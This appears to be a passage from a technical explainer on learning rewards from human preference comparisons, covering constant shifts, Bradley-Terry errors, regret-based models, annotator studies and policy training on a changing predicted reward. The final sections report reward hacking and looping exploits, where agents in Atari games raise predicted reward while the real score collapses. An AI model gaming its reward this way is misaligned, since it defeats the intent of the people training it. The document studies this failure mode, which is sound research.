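All the clips for a given task have the same number of steps, $k$, so adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step adds $kc$ to both totals. The gap between the totals stays the same, and so do the predicted probability and the loss. More labels can't determine $c$, because each possible answer has the same probability under both rewards.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse the task. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If the goal is five steps away, the agent loses 5 points by going straight there and more by wandering for 50 steps first. Adding 2 to the reward at every step means that each step earns 1 point. Going straight to the goal then earns 5 points and wandering for 50 steps earns 50, so the best policy is never to arrive. Yet both rewards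 predict the same answers to every comparison between clips of equal length.

The problem arises only if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. If every episode has 1,000 steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

Researchers who learn rewards from demonstrations have seen the effect in practice. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose it. In both, the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or step into a state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always learns negative rewards will do well on the second task and badly on the first, regardless of whether it has learned anything else about them.

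*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested this on navigation tasks. Agents trained on rewards that were always positive ran to the time limit in every environment and learned none of the tasks. Rewards that were always negative worked where the only way to end an episode was to finish the task. In a task where episodes could end in other ways, agents trained on always-negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded less often than agents trained on rewards that could be positive or negative, because some ended the episode as quickly as they could without finishing the task.

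Christiano and colleagues avoided the constant-shift problem by removing variable-length episodes. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. They replaced that ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted, but the agent received no signal when it lost a life or a game, so it experienced one continuous episode. They explain that endings leak information about the task. An agent that earns positive rewards will learn to stay upright simply because falling ends those rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect that the constant-shift problem is part of the reason fixed-length episodes are common in this field.

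Removing episode boundaries can cause new problems. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air, but the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues never learned to do so. Without episode boundaries, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the extra time spent shooting enemies made up for it.

Another solution is to compare clips that end at different times. Suppose one clip reaches the goal in three steps and another in one, after which nothing happens and the reward is zero. Adding $c$ to the reward for each step before the end adds $3c$ to the first total and $c$ to the second, so the answers depend on the constant. Knox and colleagues included such pairs in their data. In their grid worlds, the summed-reward model performed very poorly without this kind of correction, with both simulated and human preferences.

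Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments, with Bradley-Terry errors and a known error rate, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including the constant. The constant can be determined because their fragments can be of any length, so a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. People who compare two 1.5-second clips never make that comparison, so their judgements leave the constant undetermined.

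If people compare only whole trajectories from the start, their judgements determine the reward less fully. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward is then determined only up to potential shaping, meaning bonuses and penalties that cancel out over a complete trajectory, and up to changes in places the agent can't reach. Neither kind of change affects which policy is best in the same environment.

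### Why the method needs mistakes

Even an overseer who never makes a mistake can give answers that leave out something the agent needs. Knox and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent chooses once between playing safe, for a reward of 0, and a gamble that is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe.

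Three one-step clips are possible: a win, a safe choice and a loss. An error-free overseer prefers the win to the safe choice and the safe choice to the loss, whether the prize is 11 or 9. The database of comparisons is therefore the same for both prizes, however large it grows, even though the best action under one is the opposite of the best action under the other.

Suppose the overseer makes Bradley-Terry errors, with rewards divided by ten in the formula so that mistakes are reasonably common. They prefer the safe choice to the loss 73.1% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe choice 75.0% of the time if the prize is 11, and 71.1% if it is 9. The frequency of mistakes therefore indicates the size of the difference in reward. If the first preference is weaker than the second, the prize is larger than the loss, and the agent should gamble.

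Measuring these frequencies well enough to tell 75.0% from 73.1% with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 4,000 judgements of each pair, several times the number of labels in an entire robot run. In practice, the same two clips are rarely compared twice, so the network has to estimate the frequencies from single answers about many similar pairs.

Skalse and colleagues show more generally that, given unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors are strictly more informative than error-free ones, because the errors make it possible to infer how large the reward differences are, not only which total is larger. They add that this depends very heavily on the precise form of the errors and doesn't hold for many other kinds.

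The simulated overseer of 2017 never made a mistake, yet agents trained on its answers did well. One reason is that longer clips can contain several events. If a clip could include a win and a loss, an error-free overseer would compare it with two safe choices. The win and loss would total +1 if the prize were 11 and −1 if it were 9, so the answer would reveal which prize applied. The gambling example rules this out because it has only one decision, at the start. Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers both situations. An error-free ordering of all fragments determines the reward up to its scale in some environments, but in others it determines little more than the order of the individual rewards and which are zero.

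Longer clips don't always solve the problem. Knox and colleagues construct a deterministic counterexample for any fixed clip length. In a version with one-step clips and invented numbers, an agent can leave a room through a bad exit, for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. If each step of the detour gives −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each step gives −6, the total is −12 and the exit is better. But a single step of the detour beats the bad exit in either case, so the error-free answers are the same.

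Ibarz and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on Atari. A comparison of rewards 10 and 11 gets the same label as a comparison of 10 and 100, so the network needs clips with rewards in between to learn the difference. In Seaquest, the preferences did not capture how much more it was worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies.

Error-free labels also cause a problem for the fit. If the network ranks every pair correctly and there are no ties, doubling all its rewards makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so there is no best fit and the rewards can keep growing. The weight penalty stops this growth, but the relative sizes of the rewards then depend on the penalty and the design of the network as well as on the overseer's answers.

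Two other approaches would supply the missing sizes without relying on mistakes. An overseer could compare gambles, choosing between "an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10" and "nothing". Skalse and colleagues show that error-free answers to such questions determine the reward closely enough to find the best policy. Knox and colleagues prove that error-free answers would also be enough if people judged clips by regret.

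### The rationality parameter

The usual way to describe how often an overseer makes mistakes is to multiply the gap by a number, $\beta$:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the overseer chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, mistakes become rarer, and in the limit they disappear. Some researchers use a temperature, $T=1/\beta$, instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling the temperature lowers an overseer's chance of getting a pair right from 90% to 75%.

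The 2017 formula has no $\beta$, which is the same as setting it to 1 for everyone. For a single overseer, this is mostly a choice of units. A reward $r$ with $\beta=2$ predicts the same answers as a reward $2r$ with $\beta=1$, so the network can make up the difference by scaling its output. The normalisation step then discards the scale.

The choice of $\beta$ matters more when the learner can't rescale the reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) had a program choose among 1,000 candidate rewards for a grid world. When the simulated human made many mistakes, assuming $\beta=1$ gave much worse results than estimating $\beta$ first. They estimated it by giving the human four known reward functions and asking for five pieces of feedback on each. The estimate worked almost as well as the true value.

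They also found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it, so they advise guessing low when in doubt. Suppose the true rewards of two clips differ by 1 and the human picks the worse one. Under the true reward, this answer has a probability of 27% if the learner assumes $\beta=1$, but only 0.005% if it assumes $\beta=10$. The learner that assumes $\beta=10$ therefore nearly rules out the true reward because of one mistake. If the human never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the answers whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes.

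### When the errors follow a different rule

A wrong value of $\beta$ scales all the gaps by the same factor, but assuming the wrong form of error changes their proportions, which rescaling cannot correct. The table illustrates this with the random-answer term, listing the gap that best fits each rate of agreement with and without it.

| Share of answers favouring the first clip | Gap, plain formula | Gap with 10% random answers |
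|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | no finite value |

The assumption about errors can change what the agent should do, even when people's answers are the same. Suppose people prefer a win to a safe choice 94% of the time and a safe choice to a loss 75% of the time, and a gamble wins one time in four and otherwise loses. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than three times as far above the safe choice as the loss is below it. The plain formula puts this ratio at 2.5, so the agent should play safe. Adding the random-answer term raises the ratio to 3.6, so the agent should gamble.

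Estimates of large reward gaps are the least reliable, because they depend on rare answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $\hat P(1-\hat P)$, so a pair with a 99% favourite gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as an evenly matched pair. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows how errors in extreme probabilities spread to other comparisons. Suppose option A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. One trained model puts A's chance against C at 99.99% and another puts it at 98.01%, each about 1% off. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model then gives A a 99.5% chance against B (the paper prints 96%), and the second gives it 50%. The 10% term limits the damage a single label can do, but it also makes the largest gaps harder to estimate, as the last rows of the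 table show.

Mistakes may also depend on something other than the reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts a simulated overseer who errs mainly on close pairs with one who gets a fixed share of all pairs wrong. The second overseer produces labels that no reward function can explain. The 2017 formula allows for both kinds of error, in a fixed proportion. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers errors that depend on features of the clips, such as how alike they look. Two clips can look almost the same and have very different rewards, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. A high error rate on such pairs would lead the predictor to underestimate the difference in reward.

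It is less clear how much such errors matter in general. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a wrong model of how people err did far more damage than the errors themselves, which sometimes even helped when the learner modelled them correctly. In one example, a person looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward, missing a better one further away. A learner that assumes ordinary random errors infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

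*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more optimistic. It proves that a tiny error in the model of the human can, in the worst case, produce a huge error in the reward, but the proof requires a human whose biases fall on exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition that many ordinary biases satisfied in the paper's experiments, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a better model of human mistakes lowers this bound. Both papers mainly concern people who demonstrate a task, so their results don't apply directly to comparisons of clips.

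With several annotators, the formula can misrepresent their preferences even if nobody makes a mistake. If three out of four people firmly prefer the first clip and the fourth firmly prefers the second, the plain formula fits a gap of 1.10. It fits the same gap to a single overseer who finds the clips nearly equal and picks the first one three times out of four. The predictor loses the strength of each person's preference and records a mild preference that none of the four holds.

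## Whether people judge a clip by its summed reward

Christiano and colleagues used each clip's summed reward, or partial return, in the Bradley-Terry formula. This sum doesn't account for the state the agent is in when the clip ends, which a person watching may care about a lot. Knox and colleagues proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones available. If people judge by regret, a network fitted with the summed-reward formula learns something other than a reward, even when all the labels come from one consistent person.

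### Two pairs of clips

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Two clips show two steps each, so both have a partial return of −2 and the summed-reward formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. But the agent walks towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. They suspect that their readers will prefer the first clip.

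In another pair of clips, one shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, so the car hasn't lost any points. In the other, a car narrowly avoids a crash, escaping with a scrape and losing a few points. Summed reward favours the first clip, and so do the 2017 instructions, which told annotators to judge only what they saw happen.

### Regret in terms of state values

Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state $s$, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it always acts as well as possible. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and acts as well as possible afterwards. For a best action, the two are equal. For any other action, $Q^*$ is lower, and the regret of a clip of $k$ steps adds up these shortfalls:

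$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Knox and colleagues put this number into the same logistic formula as before, with the sign reversed so that the clip with less regret is more likely to win:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}.$$

If every action has a predictable result, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out, which leaves

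$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

The partial return is now only one of three terms, alongside the values of the states where the clip starts and ends. Suppose the goal in the grid world is five steps away, so the starting state is worth −5. Moving two steps towards the goal gives a partial return of −2 and leads to a state worth −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving two steps away gives the same partial return but leads to a state worth −7, so the regret is 4. The regret formula therefore predicts a 98% chance that a person will prefer the clip that moves towards the goal.

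Luck also affects partial return but not regret. Someone who buys a bad lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but the same regret as if they had lost, because buying the ticket was the same mistake. The shorter formula lacks this property when there are chance events, because the winner ends up in a better state than the loser. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat that formula as a separate model of how people choose, called change in expected return.

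Summed reward and regret rank two clips the same way if both clips start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and nothing happens by chance. The dispute therefore mainly concerns short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* avoids the problem by having its simulated overseer compare whole trajectories, on the grounds that summed reward over short clips doesn't match human judgement.

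### What regret preferences can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret identify the set of optimal policies. Suppose an overseer compares every possible pair of clips of some fixed length infinitely many times, choosing the clip with less regret more than half the time, and each clip half the time if the regrets are equal. Any reward function that best fits these choices under the regret model then has the same set of optimal policies as the overseer's reward function.

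The proof works because regret can't fall below zero. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward must reproduce every choice probability, so it ranks the clips in the same order as the true reward does. The clips at the top of this order have zero regret, so they contain only best actions. Together they show which actions are best in each state, and the optimal policies are those that use only these actions. The clip with the highest summed reward doesn't identify the best actions in this way, because reaching those rewards might have meant giving up more reward elsewhere.

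This proof doesn't require the overseer to make mistakes. In the earlier gamble example, an error-free overseer who judges by regret will prefer even a losing gamble to the safe choice if gambling is the better bet, so a single answer shows which option is better. When clips last one step, labels based on regret also reveal something about how much the overseer cares about the future, which labels based on summed reward can't. A discount factor changes only the weight of later steps, so it has no effect on a one-step total, but it does affect state values and therefore regret.

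However, the theorem assumes that the dataset contains every pair of clips, which no real dataset does, and that the learner knows how the environment works, which it must to calculate the state values. The overseer must also be able to tell the best actions from the rest in any clip, but few people could say whether a Hopper's torques were the best available. Someone who can do this already recognises optimal behaviour, so the theorem shows that comparisons can pass this knowledge on to the learner. It doesn't show that comparisons can make up for an overseer who lacks it.

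### The delivery study

To find out which formula fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. It also gained 1 point for each coin and lost 1 for each roadblock.

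The researchers taught their subjects this reward function before asking for any preferences. They expressed the points as dollars, told subjects to maximise the van's financial outcome and let them drive the van around practice maps. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 subjects gave 1,812 answers, the same ones used in the earlier test of the random-answer term.

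The researchers knew the true reward, so they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the answers better. They fitted only a scaling factor.

| Formula | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 means that the regret formula gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret describes the answers better than partial return does, but leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. Some of that variation must come from close pairs, which no formula could predict well.

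A separate test by Knox and colleagues shows more directly that people looked beyond the rewards in the clip. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people's preferences still correlated with the change in the value of the van's position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers and calculated the best policy for each. They split the data into equal parts to see how many answers each formula needed. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret formula produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both formulas always produced one, although the policies from regret usually scored slightly higher. Switching to the regret formula would therefore help little on a task this simple with a large dataset.

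This comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help that formula. Without that batch, the resulting policies did worse than moving at random. In simulations on 100 other delivery maps, the researchers trained each formula on choices that followed it exactly. Regret still led to near-optimal policies more often than partial return at every dataset size.

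The subjects had to be taught the reward first, since nobody can calculate regret without knowing it. But this gave them a clear goal, and they could see how far away it was, which made looking ahead unusually easy. Someone comparing clips of an unfamiliar robot may have little idea how good its position is. The designers tried to make optimal behaviour hard to work out from most positions on the map, so the subjects can't have followed the regret model perfectly.

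Other evidence counts against summed reward, though not necessarily for regret. In a user study for *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips of robots. They could see each clip's total reward above it, for use when they couldn't decide. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy or indirect.

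### Whose future behaviour people have in mind

Regret assumes the agent will act perfectly once the clip ends. People might instead imagine what this particular agent is likely to do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. They therefore replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the annotator expects the agent to follow.

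The researchers tested whether such expectations matter by showing people videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of the 259 participants, the researchers analysed 46 in each group. People who had seen the car crash favoured caution more than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, so it may not represent ordinary labelling.

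If this effect is general, two annotators who want the same thing can disagree just because one expects a more capable agent. It isn't obvious which expectation they should have. In a simulated grid world with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents that took random actions at a fixed rate, and varied what the simulated annotator believed about that rate. When the true rate was 50%, agents averaged a return of −7.4 if the annotator knew the rate and −8.5 if the annotator assumed a perfect agent. But when the true rate was 10%, they did better if the annotator assumed a perfect agent, averaging 3.1 against 1.5.

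Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, allow the person's expectations to be wrong altogether. Their model adds up the rewards in the clip and then adds the person's own estimate of what the final state is worth. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes this "bootstrapped return" as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t)+V(s_T).$$

Fitting $r$ and $V$ separately is meant to distinguish what a person wants from what they believe will happen. If someone wrongly thinks a van is about to reach its destination, that mistake can then show up in $V$ without distorting the estimate of $r$. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) use a similar formula in *SP3O* but base the final term on the policy the person is watching. They object to using regret because people may not know the optimal policy but can often judge where the behaviour they are watching is heading.

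Other recent work applies the regret model without testing it on people. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build a training method that scored 60.1% on one benchmark, compared with 44.5% for DPO, a widely used alternative. But these results provide little evidence about how people judge clips, because the preference data came from language models, and because KTO, a method built on a different account of human choice, scored 63.9% on the same benchmark. The most direct human evidence still comes from a small group of researchers, with Knox a co-author of the delivery study, the driving study and the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

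### When advantage passes for reward

Suppose people do judge by regret but the pipeline assumes summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what the network learns. Define the optimal advantage of an action as

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

which is its regret with the sign reversed. A person who judges by regret compares the summed advantages of two clips, just as the pipeline assumes that they compare summed rewards. The two formulas are otherwise identical, so the network learns an approximation of $A^*$. The policy then trains on it as if it were the reward.

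This is harmless if the best action in every state scores exactly 0, which is true of $A^*$ by definition. No policy can then collect more than 0 in total, and a policy reaches 0 only by taking a best action at every step. In the grid world, where the true reward is −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Going straight to the goal is therefore still the best policy.

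The mistake can even speed up training. The true reward in the grid world is −1 for every move, so the agent has to learn by experience which direction leads to the goal. The advantage is highest for the best move in each state, so it gives the agent this information immediately. In tests on 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward. This may help explain why the 2017 pipeline works as well as it does despite a poor model of human choice. Much of the training is also unnecessary, since the agent could simply choose the action with the highest score in each state.

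A fitted network doesn't return exactly $A^*$. As with rewards, comparing clips of equal length leaves a constant undetermined. Suppose the network adds 1.5 to every score, so a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. An agent that steps back and forth then gains 1 point each time it returns to where it started, and the best policy is to do this forever. If the network instead subtracts a large number, the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible, even if it ends badly.

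Knox and colleagues found that such loops accounted for nearly all the harm in their simulations. They compared agents that treated the fitted advantage as a reward with agents that chose the action with the highest fitted advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the task should end and whether the best loop's total reward was positive or negative. Treating the advantage as a reward can occasionally help, because it can accidentally bias an agent towards ending an episode when the task should end.

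One remedy, as with rewards, is to include clips in which the episode ends partway through. This moved the best action's score closer to 0 in most states, but not exactly to 0. Another is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the others. That removed the difference between the two kinds of agent in 90 grid worlds, but the researchers advise against it because it could change the best policy if people do judge by summed reward.

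Adding a constant to the predicted reward does no harm when all episodes have the same length, as in the 2017 experiments. Errors that vary from state to state can still lead the agent to the wrong states.

An advantage also transfers to new environments less well than a reward. It measures how good actions are in one environment, so if a road closes, a detour that used to be a mistake keeps its low score even when it is the only way through. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on the more favourable result that maximising the learned advantage gives an equivalent optimal policy. That result holds for the exact advantage in an unchanged environment, but whether it holds for a fitted network depends on the size and kind of the network's errors.

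### Changing the people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose between clips according to a given formula, either partial return (the summed reward) or regret. They used a version of the delivery task and again taught everyone the reward first. Some subjects saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen while choosing, but weren't told to use it. Others learned to calculate one of these numbers and practised applying it. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judgement by summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judgement by regret.

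| Change | People in each group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | 39 to 43 | significant | significant |
| Training in the same task | 10 | significant | significant |
| Training, then a different task | 10 | significant | none |
| Wording of the question | 9 | small but significant | small, not significant |

The training in regret did not carry over to a new task in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that subjects were tired, since regret is hard to calculate, and those subjects did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people in the control group already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed summed reward. That comparison supports the delivery study's main finding.

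Wording had a less predictable effect when the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, even by luck, but the question moved answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Each group in the training and wording experiments had nine or ten people, so a few unusual subjects could have influenced any of the results.

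When people's preferences matched a formula more closely, the resulting policies were usually better. But although people trained to use summed reward followed it more closely than untrained people, the rewards learned from their answers produced near-optimal policies less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed-reward preferences leave out.

The researchers say that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the reward function behind them. This is plausible in their experiments, because the subjects had already learned what every coin and sheep was worth, and learning to add up points wouldn't change those values. In ordinary labelling, however, people have no agreed list of values. Asking them about good decisions could make them overlook an outcome they would otherwise object to, and nobody could tell from the labels whether the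 question had clarified their preference or replaced it.

The plain question isn't neutral either, because it leaves people to decide whether luck counts and how far to look ahead. Two annotators may fear a crash equally, yet one may choose the car that escaped with a scrape and the other the car that is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. Telling both which rule to use removes this disagreement, which has nothing to do with their goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore compare preference labels to survey answers, where the wording of the question is part of the measurement.

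How far this justifies influencing annotators depends on the method. Asking a clear question lets people know what the researchers want to find out and leaves the judgement to them, but it had the weakest effect. Showing people the numbers worked better, but it requires the true reward, and researchers who have that don't need the labels. Training avoids this problem only if people can apply what they learned to a new task. Dandekar and colleagues make a similar distinction for videos that change what annotators expect of an agent. They recommend showing a representative sample of its current behaviour, and consider it manipulation to hide its failures in order to get the desired labels.

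Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers to different questions. A person asked to judge outcomes would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but would call buying the ticket a mistake if asked to judge the decision. The 2017 database didn't record the question, so it couldn't separate such answers.

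## Training the policy on predicted reward

The agent trains on the fitted network's predicted reward for each step as if the environment had supplied it. At each step of the 2017 robot experiments, the agent received an observation $o_t$ and chose an action $a_t$, and the predictor returned $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ in place of the built-in reward. A standard algorithm then adjusted the policy to maximise the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat r(o_t,a_t)$. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score, along with BeamRider's count of enemy ships and Enduro's speedometer, so that the network couldn't get the reward directly from the image.

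Unusually, the reward function $\hat r$ changes during training. After each refit, the agent's stored experience and value estimates still reflect the previous version.

### A reward that keeps moving

Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually keep an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for standing still under the current predictor. With $\gamma=0.99$, standing still forever is worth 100. New comparisons then lower that reward to 0.2, so standing still is worth 20, while walking is worth 50. The stored estimate stays near 100 until enough new experience lowers it, and until then the agent keeps standing still.

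An agent can also stop exploring too early. During training, a policy usually concentrates on the actions that have received the highest predicted reward. If the next refit of the reward predictor favors a different action, the agent will discover this only if it still tries that action sometimes.

In the Atari runs, the predicted reward could also have changed because of who was labelling. The predictor trained on the latest 3,000 of 5,500 labels, so by the end the first 2,500 had dropped out of its training data. The contractors had signed up for time slots. If the later ones judged differently from the earlier ones, the reward would have drifted towards the later group's preferences, and the system couldn't have distinguished this from an improvement in the fit.

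### Three ways to cope

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods. These run the current policy for a while, make the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and then discard the experience, so the policy isn't trained on stored experience with outdated rewards. For Atari, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), with 16 copies of the game running in parallel and an update after every five steps. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy.

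TRPO normally relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring, which may not be enough when the reward changes. The team therefore rewarded randomness itself, by adding a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. For a choice among separate actions, the entropy is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\,\log\pi(a\mid o).$$

With two actions, the policy's entropy is 0.693 if it picks each half the time, 0.325 if it picks one of them nine times out of ten, and 0 if it always picks the same one. The bonus added to the reward was 0.01 times the entropy for every robot task except the Swimmer, where it was 0.001 times the entropy. The team left all other settings of the learning algorithms at values known to work with ordinary rewards. A bonus of fixed size has less effect when rewards are large, which is one reason to normalise the predictor's output.

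Discarding experience is wasteful, but generating more in a simulator costs little. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25, while five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would have cost about $36.

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to reuse experience, including recordings of expert play, so they switched to deep Q-learning from demonstrations. The agent learns a function $Q(o,a)$, which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ after observing $o$, and it usually takes the action with the highest value. It learns from a store of its own last million steps and the expert's steps, which the program never deletes. The store contains no rewards, so the current predictor computes them each time the algorithm draws a batch of 32 steps.

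They also kept the reward predictor fixed for 100,000 steps of play at a time, refitting it and rescaling its output between these periods. Training repeated this cycle 500 times. The scale of the rewards also mattered for learning from demonstrations, because an extra loss term pushed the value of the expert's action at least 1 above the value of any other action. If the size of the rewards drifted, that margin would become larger or smaller relative to them.

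The agent trained on the demonstrations twice before the main loop began. The first time, the untrained predictor returned small random rewards, so the agent mainly learned to imitate the expert, which gave annotators sensible behaviour to compare. By the second time, the predictor had learned from those comparisons. Without demonstrations, Q-learning scored higher than policy gradients on Breakout and Enduro, but lower on BeamRider.

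*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience and includes an entropy bonus in its objective. It needs far fewer steps than policy-gradient methods, but reusing experience makes it vulnerable to a changing reward. After every refit of the predictor, Lee and colleagues therefore replaced all the stored rewards with the new predictor's outputs. This has much the same effect as computing rewards on demand, as Ibarz and colleagues did, since the agent never learns from an outdated reward. Neither technique corrects the value estimates, which still have to adjust through further training.

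PEBBLE also postpones the first question to the annotator. The agent begins by exploring without a task, and earns

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among the states in its store. This reward is high in unfamiliar states, so the agent learns to move in varied ways. The first comparisons can then be about recognisable behaviour, which is easier to judge than the movements of a random policy.

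### When the labels stop

These methods deal with a reward that changes as the predictor learns, and the predictor has to keep learning because it soon goes wrong if it stops. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, 5,000 for each Atari game. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to the endless rallies described earlier.

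The overseer was a program that read the true reward, so mistaken labels can't explain this. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to a change in the states the agent visits. An untrained agent moves its paddle more or less at random and misses most balls. Its clips show many misses but few winning shots, so the predictor probably learned much more about losing points than about scoring them. Once the agent could return every ball, it spent its time in long rallies, which hardly appeared in the clips the overseer had judged. If the comparisons had continued, the overseer would have judged rallies against winning shots and preferred the shots.

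The same thing can happen in any task. Fitting makes the predictor accurate, on average, for the kind of clip that people have judged. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, whether the behaviour is actually better or the predictor overrates it. A more thorough search tends to find a larger overestimate, even if the predictor is no worse. For example, if 100 kinds of behaviour are equally good, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it will overrate the highest-scoring one by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 kinds of behaviour, the average overestimate rises to about 3.9.

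### Training a new agent on a finished predictor

Ibarz and colleagues looked for such mistakes by taking the predictor from their best run on each game, freezing it, and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside their predictor, even though a reward that no longer changes ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score plummeted. This is reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want.

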